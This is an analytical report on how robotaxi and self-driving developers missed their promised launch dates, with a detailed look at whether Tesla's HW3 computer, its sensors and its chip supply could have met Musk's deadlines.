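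Mobileye, an Israeli maker of camera systems and chips for driver assistance, joined BMW and Intel in a plan for a model then called iNEXT. The car went on sale on time in 2021 as the iX, but without the automation the partnership was meant to deliver. Audi's plan with the chipmaker Nvidia ended indirectly. Audi's parent, Volkswagen, merged its self-driving unit into Argo in 2020, and Argo closed in 2022.

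Uber and Lyft wanted driverless cars because drivers take most of the fare. In January 2018 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company would have autonomous cars on the road within 18 months as a real service, not a test. Two months later an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching videos. Uber stopped testing, resumed on a smaller scale, and then handed its self-driving unit to Aurora along with a $400 million investment. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary. Both companies now book passengers into other developers' cars, including Waymo's.

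Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, took on a harder task than most developers by designing a vehicle from scratch with no steering wheel. Baidu, the Chinese search company, began charging for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing after both cities issued permits in August 2022.

Aurora has the shortest slip in the table. According to Jungblut and colleagues, it planned to start in selected states by 2023 and reach the whole country over eight more years. It moved the start to the end of 2024 and then to April 2025, and its trucks began regular driverless runs between Dallas and Houston at about that time. Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which makes the trucks. Aurora said this observer would not drive, but a strict scorer might not count the runs as a launch.

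### Waymo arrived and then grew slowly

Waymo's first promise in 2018 was for a taxi service in one metropolitan area with unusually easy roads, which was modest by the standards of the time. It had been testing cars in the Phoenix suburbs without anyone at the wheel since late 2017. In December 2018 it opened Waymo One, on schedule, to a few hundred people who had already ridden in its trials. The cars had safety drivers, whom Waymo removed for some of those riders during 2019. It opened driverless rides to the general public on 8 October 2020.

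That is a slip of 21 months, which is ordinary for the group. Waymo missed by much more on fleet size. In March 2018 it announced a deal with Jaguar for up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars in the first two years of production, which was to begin in 2020, and said a fleet that size could serve up to a million trips a day. Because both figures were ceilings, a fair score should treat them as aims, but they were still the numbers that investors and city planners had to work with.

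Waymo stayed in greater Phoenix for years. In August 2023, five years after the Jaguar deal, it got permission to charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco. It opened to everyone in Los Angeles in late 2024. Weekly paid rides then rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December, according to the investor-research firm Sacra.

Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as next. Sacra put the number at 14 in early November, which probably reflects an older count, and gave more than 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 vehicles. The Austrian writer Mario Herger repeated Bloomberg's estimates of where the vehicles were at the start of September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The San Francisco area had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more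 than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. Austin had more than 300, Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each, and several of the newer cities only dozens. About seven in ten vehicles were therefore in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, so the fleet was spread less evenly than the count of 15 cities suggests.

Half a million trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day that Waymo mentioned in 2018. Its fleet is 20% of the 20,000 cars in that plan. The percentages differ because the plan assumed that each car would make 50 trips a day, while Waymo's cars now make about 18. At today's rate, 20,000 cars would make about 360,000 trips a day.

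The growth has also become uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed Waymo's filings with California's public utilities commission. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year before but only about 8% above the peak in April. In between, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides fell to about 288,000 in July and August. In the third quarter, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars out to prepare new areas, but says that the data can't settle it. A developer in that position has less reason to add cars quickly, whatever it told investors about fleet size.

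Waymo nevertheless plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, as *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October. If it succeeds, it will have reached its 2018 target about five years late. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an intermediate target that is easier to check: 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Both figures came from people familiar with the plans, so Waymo has not publicly committed to either.

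Waymo's dates for named cities have been much more accurate. During 2024 and 2025 it said it would open in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, Las Vegas and San Diego in 2026, and it had opened in all eight by the middle of September. It opened in Austin in early 2025, as announced, and in Atlanta a few months late. It clearly missed its date for London. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) notes that Waymo's own timetable had commercial rides starting in London in September 2026, when the company had none of the three approvals it needed. Detroit and Washington, also due in 2026, were not among Waymo's 15 cities at the end of October.

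Waymo kept nine of the eleven city dates that have come due but missed its large round-number targets. The same contrast has appeared in 2026. In February Waymo raised $16 billion and said the money would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities that year (Waymo, 2026). By late October it had added nine. A date for one city usually comes after the company has begun mapping and testing there, whereas a total for the year includes cities where the work has barely started.

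### Cruise launched and then closed

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. On 30 November 2017, GM told investors that it expected to launch fleets of robotaxis in dense cities in 2019. Cruise had deliberately chosen difficult streets, arguing that a car that had learned to drive in San Francisco could easily handle other cities. In July 2019, five months before the deadline, Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, said that the company needed more testing and would miss its 2019 target, but he did not give a new date.

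Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. The rides were free at first and ran only late at night in part of the city. That June, California gave Cruise the state's first permit to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. Cruise expanded to Phoenix and Austin by the end of the year and to other cities in 2023. On 10 August 2023, state regulators let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

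On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit someone would very probably have stayed where they were.

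The DMV said that Cruise's first account of the crash had left out the dragging, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise disputed the DMV's claim, but it stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled all 950 of them in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

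GM had by then put some cars back on the road with safety drivers, but on 10 December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and moved the engineers to driver assistance for its own cars. The 2017 promise therefore counts as kept 25 months late, but a passenger who had planned around it would have had about 20 months of service. A score based only on the launch date would leave out the shutdown, so the totals below count Cruise both ways, once as kept and once as not kept.

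### Ford and Argo stopped before launch

In August 2016 Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, promised that by 2021 Ford would be building a Level 4 self-driving car in high volume for ride-hailing fleets, with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. This was a more exact promise than most. Six months later Ford committed $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a new Pittsburgh company whose founders had worked on the self-driving programmes at Google and Uber. In 2019 Volkswagen agreed to invest too, in a deal that valued Argo at about $7 billion.

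Ford publicly scaled back its promise in stages. In April 2019 Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, said that the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and that Ford's first ones would work only within narrow limits. In April 2020 Ford postponed the service to 2022, citing the pandemic. In December 2021, about two weeks before the original deadline, passengers in Miami could hail a Ford with Argo's system through Lyft, but it was an ordinary hybrid with a safety driver. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, for its own employees.

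On 26 October 2022 Ford announced that Argo would close and wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, who had replaced Hackett, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford would work on driver assistance instead and could buy full autonomy from another company if it ever became worthwhile. Argo was among the leaders by the usual measures and had not suffered a disaster like Cruise's. It closed because it could not attract new investors and its owners decided that the return was too distant.

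Anyone following Ford's statements would have had three years' warning. When a developer keeps its deadline but reduces what it promises to deliver by then, it is already falling behind.

### The base rate

None of the thirteen developers launched by its promised date. Five (38%) launched late, by 16, 19, 21, 25 and 56 months, a median of 21. Seven (54%) gave up before launching, and Nissan is still overdue. Cruise, one of the five that launched late, later gave up too. Counting it as abandoned raises that group to eight (62%) and leaves four late launches.

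The median delay of 21 months is easy to misuse because it covers only the promises that led to a launch. When all thirteen are ranked from shortest delay to longest, with those that never launched placed last, the middle one has not launched, so a delay of about two years is a good outcome in this group.

None of the thirteen promises was met on time, but Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, still puts the chance of a punctual launch at one in fifteen, or about 7%, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Even that figure may be too exact, because eleven of the promises date from 2016 to 2021, when the companies were competing for the same engineers and investors and watching one another's announcements. The promises are closer to a few bad guesses repeated than to thirteen independent trials. Waymo, however, met nine of its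 eleven city dates, so the industry's early rate is the wrong starting point for a developer with a working service that promises one more city.

If a small pilot with a safety driver aboard counts as a launch, seven of thirteen were on time, and the number that gave up without launching falls from seven to four. By that standard, Waymo was on time in 2018, Baidu in 2020 and Ford in 2021. Cruise was already driving its own employees around, and Aurora and TuSimple were hauling customers' freight well before their deadlines. Volvo also counts, since it had promised a trial in the first place.

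The generous rule can't be what the companies meant. Cruise began its rides for employees in August 2017, three months before GM promised a launch for 2019, so GM would have been promising something that had already happened. A more reasonable compromise is to count small services, but only those with nobody at the wheel. On that rule, Ford and Argo launched about four months late, Zoox's delay falls from 56 months to 25 because it carried employees in February 2023, and the median delay falls to about a year and a half. TuSimple would even count as early, since Jungblut and colleagues date its first run without a driver to December 2021, but two years later it had left the American market.

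Whether a pilot counts therefore belongs in the written promise from the start, and the same rule has to apply to every company.

### What separated the ones that arrived

The clearest difference is that companies promising vehicles for fleets or ride services delivered more often than those promising automation in private customers' cars. Four of the thirteen made the second kind of promise (Nissan, Volvo, Audi with Nvidia, and BMW with Mobileye), and none has delivered. Of the other nine, five delivered. A company that runs its own fleet can keep the cars on streets it knows, clean the sensors every night and call every car back after a bad crash, as Cruise did. A carmaker can do little of this with cars it has sold.

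The five services that launched also began very small. Waymo served a set of Phoenix suburbs, Cruise part of San Francisco at night, Baidu districts of two cities, Aurora one freeway route, and Zoox a handful of stops around the Las Vegas Strip. Lyft's promise covered most of its rides nationwide and included no smaller first stage. Starting small did not guarantee a launch, as Ford's retreat to a narrow service shows.

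Developers also differ in how willing their owners are to lose money for years after a date has passed. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports Waymo within a division called Other Bets. Hong gives that division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $372 million and its operating loss as $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, but it shows the kind of loss an owner has to accept six years after launch. Amazon has also kept funding Zoox through losses. Ford and GM, which had cars to sell and shareholders who valued them as carmakers, stopped funding their programmes. When a developer announces a new date, an outside investor or city official can ask who will pay for the programme if it runs two years late.

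Neither sensors nor spending explains the different outcomes, though both are popular explanations. Argo, Uber and TuSimple used lidar, as Waymo and Aurora did. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Ford and Volkswagen spent billions on Argo. Serious crashes played a part at Uber and Cruise, but Uber kept its unit for almost three years after the death in Tempe, and Cruise's dishonesty about its crash hurt it at least as much as the crash did. The thirteen cases are too few to support a formula, and anyone drawing a lesson from them already knows them all, so the differences between them are best treated as questions to ask about a new promise.

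### Tesla against the group

Measured from its first firm date, as the table measures most of the others, Tesla's delay on driverless taxis is longer than that of any of the five developers that eventually delivered. In April 2019 Musk promised robotaxis for the following year, and they began carrying passengers without an employee aboard 61 months late. The median delay for the five was 21 months, and the longest was Zoox's, at 56.

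Some of that gap could come from how far ahead each company was looking, because a date one year away and a date four years away are not equally hard to meet. Dividing the time each developer took by the time it had announced adjusts for this. Baidu took 1.4 times as long as it had announced, Aurora 1.5, Cruise 2.0, Zoox 2.9 and Waymo 3.3, for a median of 2.0. Tesla took about four times as long as it had announced.

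Musk's later dates look better, but any forecaster who names a new year every year will look more accurate as the event approaches. Measured from the end of 2023, the taxi slip is 25 months, the same as Cruise's, and the Austin promise of January 2025 was only about seven months late. Judged by its later dates in the same way, Aurora would be nearly punctual, since it met the last of its three. Cruise, Ford and Aurora each announced before the deadline that they would miss it, while Musk more often let the year run out and named the next one.

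Size is where Tesla stands furthest from the rest, although no developer has done well.

| Promise | Deadline | Latest count | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars | About the end of 2022 | About 4,000 vehicles of all makes, October 2026 | 20% |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 1 million trips a day | About the end of 2022 | About 71,000 a day, November 2026 | 7% |
| Baidu, 2021: robotaxis in 65 cities | End of 2025 | 22 cities, October 2025 | 34% |
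| Tesla, 2019: over 1 million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 1,958 on the Texas register, December 2026 | 0.2% |

Tesla compares more favorably on deadlines for customers' own cars. Its end-of-2021 promise is 59 months overdue, but Nissan's is 71 months overdue and the other three carmakers gave up. Tesla has kept working on the problem for longer than most of them and has given customers far more capable software, though drivers must still supervise it. Unlike the other carmakers, Musk kept announcing that the unsupervised version was less than a year away, and sold it in advance.

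## Checking whether the car's hardware was ready

All of Musk's dates for customers' cars depended on the cameras and computer already in those cars being good enough for the cars to drive themselves. Tesla had told buyers since October 2016 that they were. If Tesla was wrong, better software alone could not have made the dates achievable, because Tesla can update a car's software overnight but has to bring the car in to replace a chip.

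Most cars with FSD between 2021 and 2023 had the HW3 computer. Its successor, AI4, first reached buyers in early 2023, but Tesla's German factory was still fitting HW3 in the spring of 2024, according to *Tesla* (2026), a report from the German technology site WinFuture. A claim that a car's computer is sufficient for full self-driving is itself a forecast, because nobody can know how much computing the program needs until it is finished.

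### Inside HW3

Tesla presented HW3 to investors in April 2019. The car's eight cameras each take 36 images a second, 288 in all, and each image has about 1.2 million pixels. A processor on the chip cleans up the images and stores them in memory. Circuits called neural network accelerators then run neural networks on the images, and ordinary processor cores do the planning.

An accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total two billion times a second, so the grid performs about 36 trillion operations a second. HW3 has two chips with two accelerators each, which gives the 144 trillion operations a second that Tesla advertises.

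Tesla used two chips so that the car could keep working if one failed. Each chip was to receive the same images, work out its own plan and compare it with the other's before the car acted. A car with no driver needs a backup like this because nobody can take the wheel if a chip fails. But if either chip must be able to drive the car alone, the software has to fit within one chip's capacity of 72 trillion operations a second. A developer can loosen this limit by giving the backup chip a smaller program that only has to stop the car safely.

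By 2021, an independent researcher who reverse-engineers Tesla's software and posts as "green" had reported that the software no longer fit on one of the computer's two chips and was also using the other. This does little harm in a supervised car, because the driver is the backup.

HW3 had seemed to have plenty of spare computing power two years earlier. Tesla said it could process 2,300 images a second with the networks of the day, compared with 110 for the Nvidia-based computer it replaced. The cameras produce 288 images a second, so HW3 was about eight times as fast as those networks required. Musk told the investors that the cars in production had everything necessary for full self-driving and that only the software had to improve.

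### Reading the weights

To run a network, an accelerator needs the network's weights, the values it learned in training. Each HW3 accelerator has 32 megabytes of fast memory beside it. If a network is too large to fit there, the computer must store its weights in separate memory chips and fetch them each time the network runs. The speed of fetching is the memory bandwidth, which Tesla published as 68 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for each HW3 chip.

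Memory bandwidth limits how large a network the car can run in real time. Suppose the car runs the whole network on every new set of images, 36 times a second. At 68 GB/s, one chip can read about 1.9 GB of weights per set (68 ÷ 36). With one byte per weight, that allows a network of at most about 1.9 billion weights. Engineers can use a bigger network by running it less often, but at ten runs a second, a car going 70 miles an hour (31 metres a second) would travel about three metres between runs.

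The limit matters more for some kinds of network than for others. In 2019 Tesla relied on convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights across the whole image, so the accelerators can work for a long time on a few megabytes of weights fetched once. Around 2021 it began to add transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, which tend to have far more weights. An autoregressive transformer produces its output in steps, feeding the output of each step into the next, and it needs all its weights at every step.

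A transformer with a billion one-byte weights has to read one gigabyte per step, so at 68 GB/s it could run at most 68 steps a second. Each step needs only about two billion operations, so the chip would use roughly 0.2% of its 72 trillion operations per second and spend nearly all its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Real driving software does better because a transformer can process many image patches each time it reads the weights. Still, limited memory bandwidth can make a chip far too slow even when it has plenty of computing capacity to spare.

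Musk gave this explanation himself in April 2026, when he told investors that for an autoregressive transformer "memory bandwidth is the choke point" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Tesla had chosen a sensible chip for the networks of 2019 and then changed the networks. It could hardly have known in 2019 which network design would prevail, so it could not have known that the chip was sufficient.

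### Dropping radar and ultrasonic sensors

Analysts and engineers argued much more about the sensors than about memory. In 2016 Tesla listed radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors among the hardware for full self-driving. It stopped installing radar in Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021, and in October 2022 it began dropping the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances during parking.

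Both changes had drawbacks for buyers at first. Cars without radar could use Autosteer only up to 75 miles an hour and had to keep a longer following distance. NHTSA removed its check marks for several of those cars' safety features because it had not yet confirmed the features on the new version. Consumer Reports stopped listing the Model 3 as a Top Pick but reversed that decision within weeks, after the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the camera-only car and found that it braked well. Cars without ultrasonic sensors had no parking-distance display and could not park themselves. Tesla restored the display in 2023 and automatic parking in 2024.

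In April 2021, Musk defended the removal of radar by asking, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, explained the decision more fully at a computer-vision conference that June. He showed a car ahead braking hard while the radar repeatedly lost it and found it again, so the software had to treat it as a series of new objects. He also said radar had trouble with bridges, which can look like stationary obstacles in the lane. Tesla had trained its networks on about a million short video clips to estimate distance and speed, and he showed the networks tracking the braking car more smoothly than the radar had.

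The Washington Post reported in March 2023 that several Tesla engineers had been appalled by the decision to remove radar and had asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of it. The newspaper had earlier counted 107 complaints to NHTSA about Teslas braking for no reason in the three months to January 2022, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. NHTSA opened an investigation that February, citing 354 complaints. Neither count proves that removing radar caused the braking, because some of the cars under investigation still had radar and owners complain more about a fault once it is in the news.

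### Cameras alone

The best argument for using only cameras is that a driverless car needs them anyway, to read traffic lights, understand a police officer's gesture and predict whether a child on the kerb is about to run. Lidar measures shape and distance very well, but it can't tell a red light from a green one, so every developer has to make camera vision work. If cameras can also measure distance well enough, lidar is a permanent expense that adds little. Researchers at Cornell University provided some support for this in 2019. They converted the images from a pair of cameras into the kind of three-dimensional points that lidar produces, and software's accuracy at locating cars within 30 metres rose from 22% to 74% on a standard test.

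In an interview in October 2022, after leaving Tesla, Karpathy argued against extra sensors on engineering grounds. Each one needs suppliers, software, calibration and people to maintain it, and it changes from one model year to the next. This work takes a team's time away from vision.

The opposing argument is that a second system can catch the first one's rare failures. Suppose a camera system misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours of driving, and a separate system using radar and lidar does so equally often. If the two fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Making cameras alone that reliable is much harder than making two ordinary systems. Mobileye planned its driverless cars this way, with one system using cameras and another using radar and lidar. Low sun and darkness blind a camera but not lidar, so the failures should be at least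 partly independent.

The sensors' failures are never completely independent, since heavy rain affects them all. The multiplication also assumes that the car brakes when either system detects an obstacle, which means it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when the two agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses more real obstacles. Musk's question about disagreement was therefore serious, but it was a reason to combine the sensors carefully, as other developers did. The critics' best example came from NHTSA's October 2024 investigation of four crashes of Teslas using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

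Some of Tesla's robotaxis now run without an employee aboard, using cameras and AI4 computers but no lidar, so anyone who said in 2021 that this was impossible was wrong. The taxis have not shown that cameras are enough everywhere, because they keep mostly to low-speed routes in mapped zones, and Musk said in December that Tesla staff still move stuck Cybercabs remotely, as Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports. They also haven't driven far enough for anyone to say much about deaths. American drivers have about one fatal crash in 80 million miles, and the highest reported total for the taxis is 3.3 million miles.

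These taxis are no evidence about HW3, which none of them uses.

### How Musk's answer on HW3 changed

In January 2023, shortly before AI4 reached customers, Musk said that refitting older cars with it would not be economical and that those cars would not need it. He suggested that HW3 might be two or three times safer than a human, and AI4 five or six times safer. In October 2024 he acknowledged some chance that HW3 would not be safe enough without supervision. Quartz (2026) quotes him saying in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of people who had bought FSD, which would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done".

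Tesla then seemed to hesitate, as its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in October 2025 that the company had "not completely given up on HW3". On the April 2026 call, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" and that it had one eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth.

That fraction doesn't match the published figures. Tesla gave 68 GB/s for HW3, and AI4 has 224 GB/s, so HW3 should have had almost a third of AI4's bandwidth. Musk explained the gap on 3 December 2026, when an owner asked about it at the annual shareholder meeting in Texas. He said Tesla had planned a threefold difference, but a fault in the chip's network controller had made it eightfold. Tesla had used another company's design for the controller. "Network" here probably means the wiring that carries data around the chip, not a neural network.

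Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the fault, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. Tesla had previously said HW3 fell short because the driving software needed more computing power than expected.

By his ratio, the effective figure is 28 GB/s (one eighth of 224 GB/s), which is 41% of the 68 GB/s that Tesla published.

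| | HW3 as published | HW3 by Musk's ratio | AI4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 68 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 224 GB/s |
| Share of AI4's bandwidth | 30% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Largest network a chip can read 36 times a second | 1.9 GB | 0.8 GB | 6.2 GB |
| Readings of a 1 GB network per second | 68 | 28 | 224 |

The 28 GB/s is one eighth of AI4's published 224 GB/s, and the real figure may be lower because no chip reaches its published bandwidth in practice. If AI4 reaches 80% of its published bandwidth, or 179 GB/s, one eighth of that is about 22 GB/s. Even without the fault, HW3 would have fallen short of its published 68 GB/s, so the fault accounts for most of the gap between 68 and 28 GB/s but perhaps not all of it.

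Nobody has shown that HW3 would have been enough even without the bad component, so we can't conclude that the component caused the missed dates. HW3 would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and cars with AI4 did not drive without a human until 2026, and then only in limited zones. Tesla's two explanations, that the software grew and that the chip was worse than its specification, can both be true. Either way, on Musk's later account, the cars that most FSD customers owned could not have driven themselves by any of the 2021 to 2023 deadlines, however good the software became.

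### What an outsider could have known in 2021

Outsiders could not see the fault. The 68 GB/s figure comes from the memory chips on the board, which move 16 bytes at a time, 4.27 billion times a second. Anyone who opened the computer could confirm it from the part numbers. Measuring the rate the chip actually achieved would have required running test programs on it, and Tesla neither sells the chip nor lets outsiders program it. Owners saw only the finished software, which Tesla had already trimmed to fit the hardware.

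Tesla was better placed to detect the slow memory. Chip designers routinely measure memory speed on the first samples from the factory, so it would be surprising if the company had needed seven years to notice. But Musk didn't say when Tesla noticed, and slow memory does less harm to small convolutional networks, so the company may not have worried about it until the networks grew.

Outsiders did have other signs, and the most useful was that the same claim had already failed once. Tesla had said that its 2016 cars had all the hardware needed for self-driving, but it then had to replace their computers with HW3 (Electrek, 2025). Tesla also dropped two of the three types of sensor on its 2016 hardware list. A car can still be capable of driving itself without radar, but the list could not have been a worked-out requirement if Tesla was able to remove those sensors.

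Competitors were also planning for much more computing. Nvidia responded to Tesla's 2019 presentation by pointing out that its own computer for driverless cars performed 320 trillion operations a second, more than twice HW3's total. In January 2021 the Chinese carmaker NIO announced a car with 1,016 trillion, seven times HW3's total. Neither company was neutral, since Nvidia was selling chips and NIO was selling cars, and raw operations later proved to be the wrong measure. Still, their figures showed that informed engineers disagreed severalfold about how much computing a self-driving car needed.

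The clearest reason for doubt was that no HW3 car had ever driven the public without a human ready to take over. Until one had, Tesla's claim that HW3 was sufficient rested on an estimate of how large its unfinished software would become, and programs usually grow. The researcher "green" had already seen the software filling up the spare chip. A careful outsider in 2021 could not have said that HW3 would fail, but had good reason to put the odds that it was adequate at roughly even, and to lower the chance of any date that depended on it.

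Tesla's current date, the second quarter of 2027, does better on the same test. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the software due then already runs in the Model Y taxis. AI4 has therefore done what Tesla is promising, at least in the taxi zones, whereas HW3 had not done what Tesla was promising in 2021. Outside those zones, the claim that AI4 is adequate is still a forecast.

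### What Tesla has offered owners of HW3 cars

About four million cars have HW3. According to an estimate in WinFuture, only about 300,000 of their owners, or 7.5%, bought FSD, and Tesla has made nearly all its offers to that group.

| Date | Offer | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Free upgrade for FSD buyers if HW3 proves inadequate | Musk has conceded that it is inadequate; no upgrade |
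| January 2025 | New computer for FSD buyers | Not delivered |
| April 2026 | Discounted trade-in for a car with AI4 | No published amount |
| April 2026 | Replacement of the computer and cameras | No date or price |
| April 2026 | Reduced form of FSD version 14 by the end of June | Available as V14 Lite; the driver must supervise |
| December 2026 | Transfer of FSD to a new Tesla, with a discount | No amount, start date or conditions |

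The replacement is the only offer that would make an existing car capable of what its owner paid for, and it would take more than a new circuit board. Musk said in April that Tesla would have to replace the cameras as well. AI4 cars have sharper ones, but he did not explain whether the old cameras are inadequate or just don't work with the newer computer. Electrek points out that the AI4 computer doesn't fit into HW3 cars, so Tesla would need to design a new one. According to WinFuture, the new computer would most likely be based on a planned chip called AI4.5, but Tesla has reportedly cancelled that chip (Hindustan Times, *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues*, 2026).

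Musk thought ordinary service centres would convert cars too slowly and proposed "micro-factories" in large cities. If Tesla opened ten and each converted 100 cars a day, 300 days a year, they would need a year for the 300,000 cars whose owners bought FSD and more than 13 years for all four million. In April Musk said converting every HW3 car would make sense over time, because the cars could then join the robotaxi fleet. Tesla has not announced a site, and 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026) reports that he gave no update on the plan at the December meeting.

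Shareholders had tried to get an answer in October. Before each earnings call, they submit questions through a website called Say and vote on them with their shares. The fifth-ranked question, backed by 652,900 shares, asked when HW3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Lambert reports that Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions, including some that ranked lower, but skipped that one. Nobody mentioned HW3 during the call. Lambert considers the skipped question the most important. Tesla did answer the second-ranked question, about when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars, but that answer means little to most HW3 owners unless they also know about upgrades.

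By December the emphasis had moved from repairing old cars to selling new ones. A shareholder asked whether people who had bought FSD for an HW3 car could move it to a new Tesla and also get a discount, and Musk agreed. But Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, found that the FSD transfer page on Tesla's website still gave 31 March as the programme's end date. An owner who ordered a car because of Musk's answer would therefore want the transfer and the discount in the contract.

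Such an owner, having paid up to $15,000 for FSD, would have to buy another car to keep it and would still have to supervise the new one. An owner who never bought FSD gets nothing from the offer, although Tesla advertised that owner's car too as having all the hardware it needed. Electrek (2025) reports that in 2022 a judge ordered a free computer for one owner who wanted only to subscribe to FSD, because of that advertising. The order covered only that owner's car, which had the computer that came before HW3.

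## Checking chip supply and training computers

Tesla was short of chips for much of 2021 to 2023, but a shortage can explain a missed date only if the promised event needed the missing chip. Self-driving involves three separate chip supplies. Ordinary car chips run seats, windows and airbags. Each car also needs a self-driving computer, HW3 or AI4, to run the driving software. Engineers develop that software with training chips in data centres.

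### The shortage of ordinary car chips

Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic and could not get their places in the queue back when demand recovered. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's production that year by 7.7 million vehicles.

The chip shortage hurt Tesla less than most carmakers. 42HOW's *Tesla’s 2021 Q2 financial report* (2021), from a Chinese electric-car site, records a brief shutdown of the Fremont factory in February and a two-week stoppage of the Model Y line in Shanghai in April. Tesla still delivered 386,181 cars in the first half of the year, over 115% more than in the same months of 2020, when the pandemic closed Fremont for weeks.

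Fortune (2021) reported that in July 2021 Musk called chip supply "fundamentally the governing factor on our output". Tesla kept production going by buying whatever substitute chips it could find. Each substitute needed new firmware, the low-level software that controls a part. According to AllMind's *TSLA Q2 2021 Earnings Call*, Musk said Tesla wrote this firmware in a matter of weeks. Tesla listed 19 new controller variants in its quarterly report, quoted in The Independent's *Tesla is surviving global chip shortage by rewriting vehicle software*. Tesla also gave cars priority over the Powerwall, its home battery, according to Utility Dive.

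Most of the scarce parts were cheap. On the January 2022 call, Musk cited the little chip that moves a seat back and forth. He said a car has at least 10,000 different parts, and output depends on whichever is hardest to get that week. He thought panic buying had made the shortage worse, as it had with toilet paper in 2020. Tesla would launch no new models in 2022, because one would have used up engineers and parts and reduced the total number of cars built.

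The chip shortage limited car production and may have slowed self-driving development too. Musk said that Tesla had spent a lot of engineering and management time in 2021 on changing chips and rewriting code. But people who write software for seat controllers don't usually train neural networks. On the same call, Musk forecast full self-driving within the year, so he evidently did not think the shortage would prevent it.

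### The missing steering unit

The chip shortage directly affected self-driving in one known case. On 7 February 2022 CNBC reported, citing two employees and internal correspondence, that Tesla had left out one of the two electronic control units in the steering racks of some Model 3 and Model Y cars built in Shanghai. Reuters, in a summary carried by Euronews (2022), gave the number as tens of thousands of cars, shipped to China, Australia, Britain, Germany and elsewhere. Tesla left out the units to meet its sales goals for the last quarter of 2021 and did not tell the buyers.

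The missing unit was a backup, needed for the same reason as HW3's second chip. If the remaining unit fails, a driver can still turn the wheel, with more effort. Tesla North's *Tesla Excluded Unneeded Steering Part in Model 3/Y to Bypass Chip Shortage* (2022) reports that Tesla employees treated both units as necessary for Level 3 in their internal discussion. If Tesla ever released Level 3 software, a service centre would have to fit the missing unit, according to 42HOW's *Tesla reduces the steering system's electronic components* (2022).

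Less than two weeks before CNBC's report, Musk told investors that every car Tesla had made in the past three or four years would be able to serve as a robotaxi. If CNBC was right, that was untrue of these cars unless they went to the workshop, regardless of any changes to their software or computers, and nobody outside the company could have known this from the call.

### Plenty of self-driving computers

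Tesla's self-driving computer, HW3, had run short at least once. In early 2020 Tesla shipped some Chinese-built Model 3s with the older computer, blamed supply problems during the pandemic, and promised a free replacement. Executives did not include HW3 when they listed troublesome parts in 2021 and 2022.

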